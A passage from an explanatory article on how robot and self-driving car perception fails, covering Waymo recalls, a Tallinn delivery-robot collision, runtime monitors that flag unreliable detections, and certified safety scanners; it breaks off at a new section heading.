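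A thin chain across a driveway may return only a few lidar points, which a noise filter can remove. A closed gate is large and easy to detect, but planning software might predict that it will open. Waymo's report attributes the collisions to the way the software detected the object "or how the Waymo ADS responded to the detection", so it doesn't establish whether the fault lay in perception or in planning.

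Waymo finished installing the corrected software by the end of 2024, more than four months before it filed the recall. The company said the new version "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions, which is a weaker claim than saying it eliminated them.

### Hazards that the car detected

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. According to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and kept going. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles with its fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems.

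Waymo does not explain why the car kept going. A plausible reason is that the planner has to let the car drive through some water, since a car that stopped for every puddle would be stranded whenever it rained. Whether the car should drive through depends on the water's depth, which neither a camera nor a standard automotive lidar can measure if the water is muddy. A cautious developer would make the car stop on faster roads whenever the depth is unknown, and accept the needless stops.

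Waymo's first remedy narrowed the cars' operating domain without changing how they respond to water. It used weather-related controls and altered maps to keep the cars away from faster roads with an elevated risk of flooding. This can be done in a day, as it was here, but it protects the car only if the forecast and the map identify the flooded road in advance. In its letter acknowledging the recall, NHTSA reminded Waymo that it still had to supply a final remedy.

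US drivers generally have to stop while a school bus has its red lights flashing, because children may be crossing. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo cars stopped or began to stop for such buses, then drove on before the lights had gone off or the bus had pulled in its stop arm.

The software update that followed may not have worked. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into the update, covering nearly 3,000 vehicles. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the update, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), which carries a Reuters report.

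Reuters also describes a collision that led to one of two recalls Waymo filed that month. A Waymo car was following a police officer's directions at an intersection when something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo has not published the details, but the description suggests that the car stopped following the officer's instruction when it lost sight of the officer. The car has to retain a hidden person's instructions as well as their position, so a tracker that only keeps the position for a second or two does not solve this. Waymo completed a software update on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

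### Closed lanes that looked like free space

Individual cones at the edge of a closed lane are simple to detect, but it is harder to recognise that a row of them closes the empty space beside it. US guidance lets road crews place these cones up to 130 feet (40 m) apart on a 65 mph road. An occupancy grid therefore shows most of the line as free space, along with the lane behind it up to the first worker or lorry.

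In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo reports that its cars entered freeway construction zones 13 times. Six cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned roadworks in Phoenix, one on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving, then lifted the restrictions after changing its procedures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where crews were working.

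Waymo says the May entries may have happened because the software failed to recognise the construction zone or because it gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The second would be a planning error. Suppose a planner assigns a penalty of 10 to staying close to a merging lorry and 5 to crossing a line of cones. If it has to do one or the other, it will always cross the cones, however well it has detected them. Raising the cone penalty to 20 would keep the car in its lane, but the car might then brake hard beside the lorry.

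The June remedy addressed both by improving the recognition of construction zones, giving them higher priority and making cars slow down when they might already be in one. Waymo also made it easier for its remote staff to help. The company resumed freeway driving on 25 June, and by 29 June all its driverless vehicles had the new software.

The problem came back in the autumn. The new recall documents list eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The eight presumably include three cars that entered a closure on Highway 101 on 5 November (Associated Press, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Separately, a Waymo car tried to overtake police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Highway 280, and drove briefly onto the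 shoulder.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways starting 11 November. It cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" and said the cars had kept entering closed lanes despite earlier corrective actions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all its markets. It said the closed-lane events had caused no collisions or injuries and that it was working with the state to resume service.

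The number of vehicles differs from one recall to the next:

| Problem | Recall filed | Vehicles | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gates and chains | May 2025 | 1,212 | Software, already installed |
| Flooded roads | May 2026 | 3,791 | Limits on where cars drive, final remedy pending |
| Construction zones | June 2026 | 3,871 | Software, installed by 29 June |
| Closed freeway lanes | November 2026 | 4,488 | No freeway driving, final remedy pending |

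The first three totals come from the reports in NHTSA's files and the fourth from Rivers. Adding them together would count many vehicles more than once, because each recall covers much of the same fleet. A software recall covers every vehicle that runs the software, so the totals mostly reflect the growth of Waymo's fleet rather than how dangerous each fault was.

The problem returned after a targeted update, which is perhaps the most worrying part of this case. It suggests that Waymo's tests before 25 June did not include enough of the layouts its cars later encountered. Road crews lay out closures differently from night to night, so a network trained on last month's closures may not recognise the next one.

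### A child behind a parked car

On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car with no one at the wheel hit a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, California. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the child ran across the street from behind a double-parked SUV during morning drop-off. Other children, a crossing guard and several more double-parked vehicles were nearby. Waymo reported that the child had minor injuries.

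No sensor on the car could have detected the child through the SUV, so this may not have been a detection failure. Waymo said at the time that the car detected the child as soon as they began to emerge, and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact. NHTSA and the NTSB are both investigating.

If Waymo's figures are right, a slightly lower speed could have prevented the collision. Braking from 17 to 6 mph at 6 m/s² takes 4.2 m. At the same braking rate, a car travelling at 15 mph stops in 3.7 m, so it would have stopped about half a metre short of the child.

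NHTSA's investigators are therefore right to ask whether the car drove cautiously enough given the school, the time of day and the children in view. They also plan to examine the speed limits and what the car did after the impact. Waymo has argued that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at a higher speed, about 14 mph. That may well be true, but the comparison only covers reactions after the child appeared. A careful driver might have slowed down earlier, after noticing the children and the double-parked cars.

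### Braking for nothing

False detections appear less often in official records because most of them don't cause a crash. The largest US case began in February 2022, when NHTSA opened an inquiry into unexpected braking by Tesla's driver-assistance system. In nine months, the agency had received 354 complaints about 2021 and 2022 Model 3 and Model Y cars, a group of an estimated 416,000 vehicles. Drivers said their cars braked suddenly at motorway speeds with nothing in front of them, sometimes repeatedly on one trip.

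NHTSA closed the inquiry in July 2026. The complaints remain allegations, but closing an inquiry does not by itself show that the cars had no fault.

The danger of a false stop depends on how hard the car brakes and how closely others follow. If both drivers slow down by the same amount, the gap between them shrinks by the speed lost times the second driver's reaction time. If a car wrongly slows by 6 m/s and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react, the gap shrinks by about 9 m. At 60 mph, only someone following within a third of a second would hit the car. If the car slows by 16 m/s, the gap shrinks by 24 m, which is nearly all of a one-second following distance.

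Uber's one-second pause shows how a precaution against false braking can delay the response to a real obstacle. NHTSA is now looking for the same trade-off at Tesla. One of its July requests covers every change since April 2023 meant to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and any effect those changes had on the number of misses. If Tesla raised a threshold to stop cars from braking at glare, the same change could have contributed to the crashes under investigation. So far this is only a possibility raised by NHTSA's request.

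### A delivery robot and a bus

At about 6 p.m. on 26 October 2026, a Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing in Tallinn, Estonia, against a red light. A bus driver braked sharply, the bus and the robot collided, and standing passengers fell. The city's transport company said up to nine people were injured (Daily Baltic, *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers*, 2026).

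Starship accepts that its robot misread the signal. Its chief operating officer blamed the dim evening light, an illuminated advertisement behind the traffic light and the way the signals lined up from the robot's position. He also said the robot's light sensor had malfunctioned, IT之家's *送货无人车闯红灯致9人受伤，Starship公司甩锅广告牌、否认肇事逃逸* (2026) reports. Starship routed its robots away from the junction while it investigated, according to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*.

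The explanation is plausible. With a camera focal length of 600 pixels, a lamp 20 cm across on the far side of a 12 m road is only 10 pixels wide in the image, and a bright panel behind it can be many times larger. A map of known signals would help the robot look in the right place, but it would not show which light was on. A robot that cannot read a signal with confidence can wait at the kerb, and the usual consequence is a late delivery.

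The two sides disagree about what happened next. Loštšin (2026) reports in *Passengers injured after collision between bus and delivery robot in Tallinn* that the robot left before the police arrived. Starship denies that the robot fled and says it waited about ten minutes before support staff moved it off the road. A board member of the transport company said the police would have to establish the facts.

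In Tallinn, the injuries came from the bus driver's attempt to avoid hitting the robot. Developers of small robots often point out that a light, slow machine can do little damage in a collision, but a safety analysis that considers only the force of the robot's impact would miss this kind of harm. It would also miss that the robot's brakes were no help, since the safe decision was not to enter the road.

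### Gaps in the record

Incident counts are not enough to tell whether Waymo's June update made closed lanes safer, because they don't account for distance driven. The company reported 13 entries over 38 days in the spring and 11 over 40 days in the autumn. The rate per mile fell by more than 70% if its cars drove three times as many freeway miles in the autumn, but rose by about 69% if they drove half as many. For the same reason, these cases do not contradict Waymo's statement, which Rivers cites, that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Testing that statement requires crash rates per mile.

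The incidents are also not independent. Seven cars made much the same mistake in the Bay Area on one day, and five did so in Phoenix on another, probably because they used the same software and encountered the same closures. The 13 entries in the spring may therefore amount to only three or four separate tests of that software. When a large fleet shares a flaw, one unusual road layout can cause many incidents within hours.

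Companies that record more also appear to have more incidents, so a short list of crashes may reflect poor records. Waymo owns its cars and can search their data for every closed lane they entered. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting.

Even a detailed recall report often doesn't state the cause. The government form has a field for it, but Waymo left the field empty in its flood and construction-zone reports and marked it "not reported" for gates and chains. Outsiders then have to infer which stage failed from a sentence or two about the defect, and a phrase such as "and/or" can cover both a detector that missed a hazard and a planner that weighed it badly. The public knows about the changing labels in Uber's system only because someone died and the NTSB obtained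 the car's data.

The public record is even thinner for small robots. The Tallinn collision made the news because it injured bus passengers. Incidents such as a warehouse robot clipping a shelf, or a delivery robot stopping just short of a cane user, usually appear only in the operator's logs, if anywhere.

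## Can a robot notice that its perception is failing?

A runtime monitor is software that checks the perception system while the robot is running and signals when the robot should not rely on that system's output. Tesla's degradation detection is one example. The detector's own confidence score is a poor monitor.

### Confidence scores and calibration

A box with a score of 0.9 does not necessarily have a 90% chance of being correct. Training keeps raising the scores of correct answers even after the network gets nearly all its training images right, so its scores on new images are often too high.

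A detector is well calibrated if 80% of the boxes it scores at about 0.8 are correct, and likewise for every other score. To check this, developers sort the boxes into bins by score and compare each bin's average score with its share of correct boxes. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of boxes n in each bin out of N in total:

ECE = Σ (n/N) · |share correct − average score|

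Suppose a detector outputs 1,000 boxes in a test. The 600 high-scoring boxes have an average confidence of 0.95, and 85% of them are correct. The other 400 have an average confidence of 0.60, and 55% of them are correct. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.10 and 0.05, so the calibration error, weighted by each group's share of the boxes, is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

The usual correction is temperature scaling, which divides every raw score z by a constant T before converting it to a probability:

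p(class) = e^(z of that class / T) / sum of e^(z/T) over all classes

A T above 1 lowers the confidence. Developers choose the value that fits best on labelled images that the network did not train on. With T = 2, confidence drops from 0.99 to 0.88 for the truck in the earlier example, and from 0.99 to 0.86 for the mattress mistaken for a truck. The classifier still labels the mattress a truck, with almost the same confidence as for the real truck.

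The correction can also fail in new conditions, because T is a single number fitted to the errors on one set of images. If those images were all taken in daylight, boxes scored at 0.9 may be correct 90% of the time by day but 70% of the time at night. Using a second T at night would require labelled night images and a reliable way to tell when to switch.

A well-calibrated confidence score can still be useless as a warning. In *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics*, Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues (2026) used recordings in which 72% of the frames were safe. A model that answered "safe" with a confidence of 0.72 every time would have almost no calibration error on these recordings, but it would never give a warning. Calibration also covers only the boxes that a detector reports, and a person the detector misses may have no box.

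### Comparing several networks

An ensemble is a group of networks trained for the same task from different random starting points. The networks tend to agree on objects like those in the training images and disagree on borderline ones. For example, four detectors might score a half-hidden person 0.7, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1. The average of 0.4 is below a threshold of 0.5, so the robot reports no person, but the standard deviation of 0.25 is a reason for caution. All four would score a bare wall near zero, so the standard deviation would be small.

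Dropout sampling imitates an ensemble with one network. The software runs the network perhaps 20 times on the same image, switches off a different random set of internal units each time, and measures how much the results vary. Neither method can reveal an error common to every run, such as missing a person in a saturated part of the image.

Both methods multiply the computing time. *Risk-aware Real-time Object Detection* (Alpizar Santana, Calinescu and Paterson, 2022) reports 0.137 seconds per image for one detector and 0.527 seconds for four on a desktop workstation. A car at 30 mph travels about 5 m in the extra 0.39 seconds. Current detectors are much faster, but four of them still need about four times as much computing as one.

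That study used ensembles to improve detection and did not test whether disagreement between the networks predicts missed objects. The ensembles reached an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of at least 0.69, while the best ordinary detector scored below 0.59.

### Measuring unfamiliarity

A detector converts each image into a long list of numbers, called features, and its last layers compute the bounding boxes from them. A distance monitor stores the features of the training images and measures how far each new image's features are from the nearest stored ones. A large distance indicates an out-of-distribution input, such as snow for a robot trained in summer.

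Many of a detector's misses happen in ordinary scenes. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, tested monitors on 2,693 photographs of people. Each monitor rejected the photographs in which it predicted that the detector had missed someone, with a threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate. The detector found 64.3% of the people in the full set of photographs. In the photographs accepted by each of three monitors that detect unfamiliar features, it found 65.1% to 65.5%, so rejecting photographs at random would have worked almost as well.

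Zimmermann and colleagues' own monitor adds DINO, a general-purpose image network trained separately from the detector. Two small networks convert the detector's features and DINO's description of the photograph into vectors. Training on known hits and misses makes the vectors point in the same direction when the detector has found everyone and in different directions when it has missed someone. The detector found 84.5% of the people in the photographs this monitor accepted. Part of the gain may come from rejecting crowded scenes, where the detector is likely to miss at least one person.

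In images of rain, snow and fog, the improvement was much smaller, from 66.1% to 71.4%. On sketches, which are unlike the training photographs, one of the unfamiliarity monitors did better than the new monitor (34.1% against 29.5%).

Results on road data are no more encouraging. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, tested monitors for a lidar detector on nuScenes. They counted a frame as bad if the detector missed a road user, or misplaced one by more than 3 m, in a corridor 50 m long and 11 m wide in front of the car. Of the 6,019 test frames, 918 (15%) were bad.

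The first column of results below is the chance that a monitor rates a random bad frame as more suspicious than a random good one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The second is the share of good frames that the monitor flags when set to catch 95% of the bad ones.

| Monitor | Ranks the bad frame higher | Good frames flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Highest confidence score in the frame | 0.436 | 95.7% |
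| Distance to the 50 nearest good training frames | 0.617 | 87.4% |
| Network trained on known misses, one frame | 0.686 | 81.8% |
| Same, four frames | 0.704 | 75.9% |

The confidence score did worse than random guessing, probably because frames with missed objects tend to contain more objects and therefore have a higher top score. Even the best monitor adds little at this setting, since only 18% of the frames it flags are bad, compared with 15% of all frames. If it only has to catch half of the bad frames, 27% of the frames it flags are bad.

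The best monitor's network needs only 0.16 milliseconds per frame on an ordinary processor. Yatbaz and colleagues recommend using the monitor as one signal among several, not as an alarm on its own.

### Comparing frames and sensors

A monitor can check a detector's output against simple rules about how objects behave over time. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) describes a monitor that raises an alarm if, for example, a nearby pedestrian disappears from the output without leaving the monitored area. In 100 difficult scenarios, the detector failed 31 times without giving a warning, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures. It raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenarios, which is consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to about 3% per scenario.

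The rules missed two failures, and in both the detector had confidently labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. The rules checked confidence and continuity, so they could not flag a confident wrong label that stayed the same. A rule against changing labels might have helped in the Uber crash, where the pedestrian's label had already changed twice when the car was still about 83 m away. Such rules cannot help with a person the detector has never found, because there is no earlier detection to compare.

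A second sensor can reveal such a person. If the lidar returns a person-sized cluster of points 8 m ahead and the camera's detector reports nothing there, one of them is wrong. The check misses anything that both sensors miss, such as a clean glass door. It also raises false alarms when the camera and lidar data are not synchronized, as with the crossing cyclist whose box and lidar points no longer line up.

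When two sensors give conflicting readings, the robot can't tell from the conflict alone which one is right. For braking, the cautious choice is to treat the disputed space as occupied. The simulated restaurant robot in *CRA* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this by keeping lidar points in its map even if they match no object in the camera image.

### Checking the camera itself

Some failures are visible in the raw image before any network processes it. Software can count saturated pixels to detect glare. It can also measure the brightness differences between neighbouring pixels, which shrink when the image is blurred or foggy. Dirt on the lens stays in the same place in the image while the scene moves past it. A frozen video feed repeats a frame exactly, whereas random sensor noise makes any two real images differ, even when the scene is motionless.

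These checks have to examine small areas of the image. A saturated patch 100 pixels wide and 200 pixels tall can hide an adult 6 m from a camera with a focal length of 600 pixels, yet it covers only 2.2% of a 1280 × 720 image. An alarm that triggers when 10% of the whole image is saturated would not go off. Checking smaller areas causes more false alarms, because a white wall has as little contrast as a covered lens. Dirt on the lens is also hard to tell from the scene while the robot is standing still.

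Checks on the image need no training and work for any kind of obstacle, but they cannot detect a network's errors on a clear image.

### Early warnings from vision-language models

A monitor could also detect danger directly instead of checking the detector for mistakes. Farooq and colleagues tested three small vision-language models on 34,912 recorded frames from robots moving indoors and through outdoor crowds. The models classified each moment as safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe, using the last 2 to 32 images and, in half of the tests, lidar and motion data. The correct labels were based mainly on measured distances, and "unsafe" meant closer than a threshold of 0.35 to 0.6 m, depending on the robot.

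The models recognised at most 1.06% of the unsafe frames in any of the 96 combinations of model, input and number of images. Their highest overall accuracy was 73.4%, barely more than the 71.6% that a model would get by always answering "safe".

A "potentially unsafe" warning could still be useful if it came before the danger. Farooq and colleagues counted a warning as timely if it left enough time for reaction, braking and a margin, but came no more than a few seconds earlier than necessary. At 1.5 m/s, the delivery robot needs half a second to react, one second to brake and a half-second margin, or 2 seconds in total. If a warning can come up to 5 seconds earlier than necessary, a timely one would come 2 to 7 seconds before the danger. The table shows the results for 86 unsafe events with that 5-second allowance.

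| Model and input | Timely | Too early | Too late | No warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL, 2 images | 19 | 49 | 11 | 7 |
| InternVL, 6 images | 18 | 51 | 15 | 2 |
| Qwen, 6 images with lidar and motion data | 15 | 51 | 12 | 8 |

InternVL with six images gave some warning before 84 of the 86 events, but a model that warned constantly would cover all 86. InternVL classified only 54% of frames correctly in this setting, so it probably warned very often when nothing was wrong. In some settings with longer image histories, it was also more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones.

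Larger models may do better, but they usually take longer to run, which uses up part of the warning time. The tests used recordings, so they do not show how a robot would behave if it acted on the warnings.

### False alarms

At ten frames a second, a monitor checks 36,000 frames an hour, so a false-alarm rate of 0.1% produces 36 false alarms an hour. A person supervising ten robots would get one every 10 seconds on average. If the detector dangerously misses someone once in 100 hours, there are 3,600 false alarms for each dangerous miss. The best monitor in Yatbaz and colleagues' comparison, set to catch 95% of bad frames, would flag about 27,000 good frames an hour at this frame rate.

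Developers can reduce false alarms by pooling, which means raising an alarm only after several suspicious frames. If false flags were independent, three in a row would have a probability of 0.001³, and a false alarm would occur about once in 28,000 hours. The alarm would come 0.2 seconds after the first flag. In that time, the delivery robot travels 0.3 m and a car at 30 mph travels 2.7 m.

False flags, like misses, are not independent, because a puddle that triggers one in one frame is still there in the next. If each false flag has an 80% chance of being followed by another, the 36 flagged frames an hour form about seven runs averaging five frames each. Requiring three flags in a row before raising an alarm leaves 4.6 false alarms an hour. Requiring ten leaves about one, but delays the alarm by 0.9 seconds, during which the car travels 12 m.

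Yatbaz and colleagues' results also suggest that pooling frames has limited value. The share of good frames that were flagged fell only from 82% to 76% when they used four frames, spanning 1.5 seconds, instead of one.

Pooling flags across frames can also suppress real alarms. If a monitor has an independent 70% chance of flagging each frame in which perception is failing, it has only a 34% chance of flagging the first three. Requiring three flags in any five frames raises the chance of an alarm within the first five failing frames to 84%, but the alarm may come up to 0.4 seconds after the first frame.

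### What should the robot do after an alarm?

Slowing down is often the best first response to an alarm, because it helps if the alarm is real and causes little delay if it is false. At half its normal speed, the delivery robot needs 0.56 m to stop instead of 1.5 m, and its cameras capture twice as many frames before it reaches an obstacle. If it has 36 false alarms an hour and drives at half speed for ten seconds after each, it loses three minutes an hour.

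A robot can also become more cautious gradually, without a separate alarm. The restaurant robot of Zheng and colleagues rates the danger of each object from 0 to 1, based on its motion, whether it could fall, its sharpness and its heat. If the evidence for one of these ratings r is weak, with a confidence c well below 1, the software raises a low rating towards a default of 0.25:

adjusted rating = r + (1 − c) · max(0, 0.25 − r)

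For example, a rating of 0.05 with a confidence of 0.2 becomes 0.21, and the robot tends to keep further away. Ratings above 0.25 stay the same, so poor evidence never makes the robot less cautious. The method can't help with an object the sensors have missed entirely. Zheng and colleagues have tested the navigation only in simulation.

Stopping is a better response in a warehouse aisle than in a motorway lane or on a pedestrian crossing. It also doesn't restore the robot's view if the cause is, for example, a dirty lens.

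Looking again from another position can restore the view. Qian, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Object- and Task-Aware Active Perception for Safe Navigation of Mobile Manipulators*, built a wheeled robot with a camera on its arm, which looks around corners while the base keeps driving. For each mapped object, the software stores the evidence that it is still in place (α) and that it has moved (β). Its uncertainty about the object is

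αβ / ((α + β)² (α + β + 1))

The variance of the Beta distribution is 0.083 when α and β are both 1, and falls to 0.008 after eight more confirming observations (α = 9). It grows again if the robot doesn't see the object for a long time. The software then evaluates up to ten camera positions by predicting how much uncertainty each would remove, giving most weight to the places the robot is about to drive through.

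Qian and colleagues tested this in three cluttered indoor scenes, with three loops in each.

| Where the arm camera looked | Loops completed without a collision |
|---|---|
| Uncertain places near the planned path | 9 of 9 |
| A point 8 seconds ahead on the path | 6 of 9 |
| Uncertain places anywhere | 3 of 9 |
| Straight ahead | 3 of 9 |
| Random directions | 3 of 9 |

Looking at uncertain places was no better than looking straight ahead unless the software also accounted for the path. In the scene with L-shaped walls, the extra views helped the robot map 73% of the occupied space, compared with at most 31% for the other methods, but they also led it to mark 8.4% of the free space as occupied, compared with at most 1.6%. The test covered only nine loops in three rooms, and the method responds to uncertainty in the map, not to an alarm from a monitor. If the detector is confidently wrong,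 the map may show no uncertainty to investigate.

A robot without an arm can turn on the spot or edge forward for a better view. If that fails, it can call a person, but only after it has reached a safe state. A remote operator might need ten seconds to understand the scene, and a car at 30 mph travels 134 m in that time. Operators who receive dozens of false alarms an hour are likely to start dismissing alarms unread.

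### Why a monitor can miss the same events

Suppose a detector misses one person in 1,000 and its monitor fails to flag one miss in ten. If the two failures were independent, one person in 10,000 would be missed without a warning. But if low sun causes most of the detector's misses and also impairs the monitor, the monitor might fail to flag 60% of them. About one person in 1,700 would then be missed without a warning, six times as many.

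The networks in an ensemble are likely to fail together when they share sensor data, for example when they all receive the same saturated image. Shared training data have a similar effect. If the training set contains no cane users, all the networks trained on it may fail to detect a cane while agreeing closely with one another.

Zimmermann and colleagues' tests on photographs fit this pattern. Adding a separately trained network as a monitor helped greatly on ordinary photographs, but much less in rain, snow and fog, where both networks received the same degraded image. The monitor was trained on ordinary photographs, so unfamiliar conditions may also explain part of the drop.

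A developer can measure how often the monitor and the detector fail together by recording data in conditions that cause misses, such as low sun, and counting how many of the detector's misses the monitor catches. A monitor can have a good average score on ordinary data and still catch none of the misses in those conditions.

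## Can an independent safety system catch what the detector misses?

A monitor that shares the detector's images or training data can miss the same people. Warehouses usually avoid this by leaving the emergency stop to a separate device. A safety-rated laser scanner, mounted low on the robot, stops the robot whenever anything enters the scanner's protective field, a zone on the floor ahead. The scanner still works if the detector has missed a person or the navigation computer has crashed.

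### The size of a protective field

The scanner is a lidar that sweeps a single horizontal plane and compares each measured distance with the boundary of the field. If anything is inside the field, the scanner switches off two output signals that the robot needs to keep moving. A cut cable or a loss of power therefore stops the robot too. The learned software still steers around people to keep the field clear, so if it misses someone, the robot usually stops abruptly.

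The field has to be longer than the robot's stopping distance. SICK's *Operating instructions S3000 Safety Laser scanner* (2025), from a German sensor maker, lists what to add for a mobile robot:

- 10 cm for general measurement error
- 20 cm if there are retro-reflectors less than 1 m beyond the field
- 15 cm if the robot's ground clearance is under 12 cm, because the scanner detects a leg and the foot sticks out in front of it
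- an amount for worn brakes, taken from the vehicle's documents

Suppose a warehouse cart brakes at 1.5 m/s². Its scanner takes 0.12 seconds to respond, and its controller takes another 0.08 seconds. All the allowances apply, including 10% of the braking distance for worn brakes.

| Speed (m/s) | Travel before braking (m) | Braking (m) | Allowances (m) | Field length (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
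| 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.81 |
| 1.5 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| 3.0 | 0.60 | 3.00 | 0.75 | 4.35 |

A cart that always used the 4.35 m field could hardly move in a busy aisle, so the scanner stores several fields and switches between them as the speed changes. The speed signal then has to be as dependable as the scanner, and SICK requires two independently wired sources, such as two wheel encoders. The scanner also has to switch early enough, because someone may already be standing inside the longer field when it becomes active.

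The allowances also apply to the field's width. A cart 0.6 m wide with low ground clearance needs a field at least 1.1 m wide, so it would stop at a doorway 1 m across. Operators may be tempted to narrow the field. IFA's *Using laser scanners* (2015), from the research institute of Germany's accident insurers, found that users often ignored the extra distances or poorly understood how scanners work.

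SICK's calculation includes the vehicle's speed but not the speed of a person walking towards it. The manual assumes that the person recognises the danger and stands still. If someone keeps walking towards the cart at 1.4 m/s as it approaches at 1.5 m/s, they collide about 0.6 seconds after the person enters the field, when the cart is still moving at 0.9 m/s. The assumption is reasonable for trained warehouse staff, but much less so for a child or a blind pedestrian on a pavement.

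### Performance Levels

The main standard for machine safety controls, ISO 13849-1, grades safety functions by how often they fail dangerously. A dangerous failure leaves the function unable to act, such as when a scanner keeps reporting a clear field while something is in it. The failure rates in the table come from Keyence's *PL (Performance Level)*, a guide by another sensor maker.

| Performance Level (PL) | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between them (hours) |
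|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 to 330,000 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 330,000 to 1 million |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1 million to 10 million |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10 million to 100 million |

IFA (2017) explains how a designer finds the performance level (PL) a machine needs. The designer asks whether the injury could be permanent or fatal, whether people are exposed often or for long, and whether they could get out of the way. A heavy cart that works among people all day can cause a permanent injury, but if it moves slowly, people can usually step aside, so it needs PL d. If people could scarcely get out of its way, it would need PL e.

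A fleet of 1,000 robots, each running 5,000 hours a year, runs 5 million hours a year in total. At PL d, the fleet would have 0.5 to 5 dangerous failures a year. A failure injures someone only if a person is in the robot's way before anyone notices the fault.

Learned detectors fail far more often than these rates allow. If a robot meets ten people an hour and its detector misses one in 1,000, it misses someone every 100 hours, a rate 10,000 times the upper limit for PL d. This comparison somewhat favors the scanner, because a Performance Level does not count people whom a working scanner misses. IFA warns that even the best failure figures are no use if a device operates in the wrong environment.

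### What a flat scanner misses

SICK limits the scanner's height on a vehicle to 20 cm so that it can detect someone lying on the floor. At that height, the scanner, like other flat lidars, misses table tops, raised forklift forks, planks and descending stairs.

For vehicles, SICK considers a resolution of 7 cm sufficient to detect people because the scanner is moving. For fixed machines, SICK warns that a scanner with this resolution may miss a human leg if the scanner is mounted too low. Thinner objects, such as a chair leg, are harder still to detect. Shiny objects inside the scanner's field can also hide part of the field.

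Fog, smoke and vapour can stop the robot when nothing is in its way, and SICK tells users to keep them out of the monitored area. Rain and dust can do the same outdoors. A setting called multiple sampling makes the scanner wait until an object appears in several scans, which filters out many drops and particles. It also lengthens the response time, so the field has to be larger.

### 3D safety sensors in 2025 and 2026

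A few safety-rated sensors that cover a volume instead of a plane are now on sale. SICK (2023) describes its safeVisionary2 as the first time-of-flight camera with PL c. Such cameras measure distance by timing the light they emit. According to SICK's *Off to the third dimension* (2023), the safeVisionary2 detects obstacles above the plane of a laser scanner.

The safeVisionary2's safety function reaches only 2 m, according to Cutting Tool Engineering's *SafeVisionary2* (2023). With the delays and allowances in the table above, that range would limit the cart to about 1.8 m/s. A single camera also falls one level short of the PL d that the cart needs. Two cameras together can reach it, according to Electromag's product page *SaveVisionary2 safety camera*.

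The ADAR, an ultrasonic sensor from the Norwegian company Sonair, received a PL d rating in June 2026. Wiley Industry News' *Adar One 3D Ultrasonic Sensor Expands Safety Concepts in Robotics* (2026) gives its field of view as 180 by 180 degrees. Like other ultrasonic sensors, it should detect clean glass.

exida's *EC Type-Examination Certificate* (2026) places the sensor in Category 2, which means that it relies on testing itself for faults. DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a guide from the accident insurers' umbrella body, explains that such a device must test itself at least 100 times as often as the safety function is needed, or test itself at that moment and still prevent the harm.

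Safety-rated radar is also available, for example from the Italian company Inxpect. Radio waves pass through dust that would trigger an optical scanner.

A learned detector is harder to certify. DGUV notes that the software section of the 2023 standard has no specific requirements for artificial intelligence. A developer therefore can't obtain a Performance Level for a neural network simply by following that section.

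*Monitoring RAS operation*, University of York guidance by Wang, Wang and colleagues, gives an example of a camera-based system. A camera above a fixed robot arm films the arm and a person working beside it. A segmentation network, trained on about 3,000 real and 29,000 simulated images, draws one box around the arm and another around the person. The software reports danger when the boxes overlap by more than 10 pixels.

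To allow for errors in the camera's calibration, the team repeated the calibration five times and found a spread of 5 cm. Widening each box by three times that amount, 15 cm, should cover 99.7% of such errors. Widening doesn't help when a person has no box, either because the network missed them or because the software discarded the detection for having a confidence below 80%.

The rule also ignores stopping time. A person walking at 1.6 m/s, the speed SICK's manual uses for fixed machines, covers 0.8 m while an arm takes half a second to stop, but the two 15 cm margins total only 0.3 m. These arms are designed to touch people without injuring them, so a small margin is easier to defend for them than for a heavy cart. Wang and colleagues say the method is not yet certified for industrial use and should not be the only safety system.

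### A simple check on complex driving software

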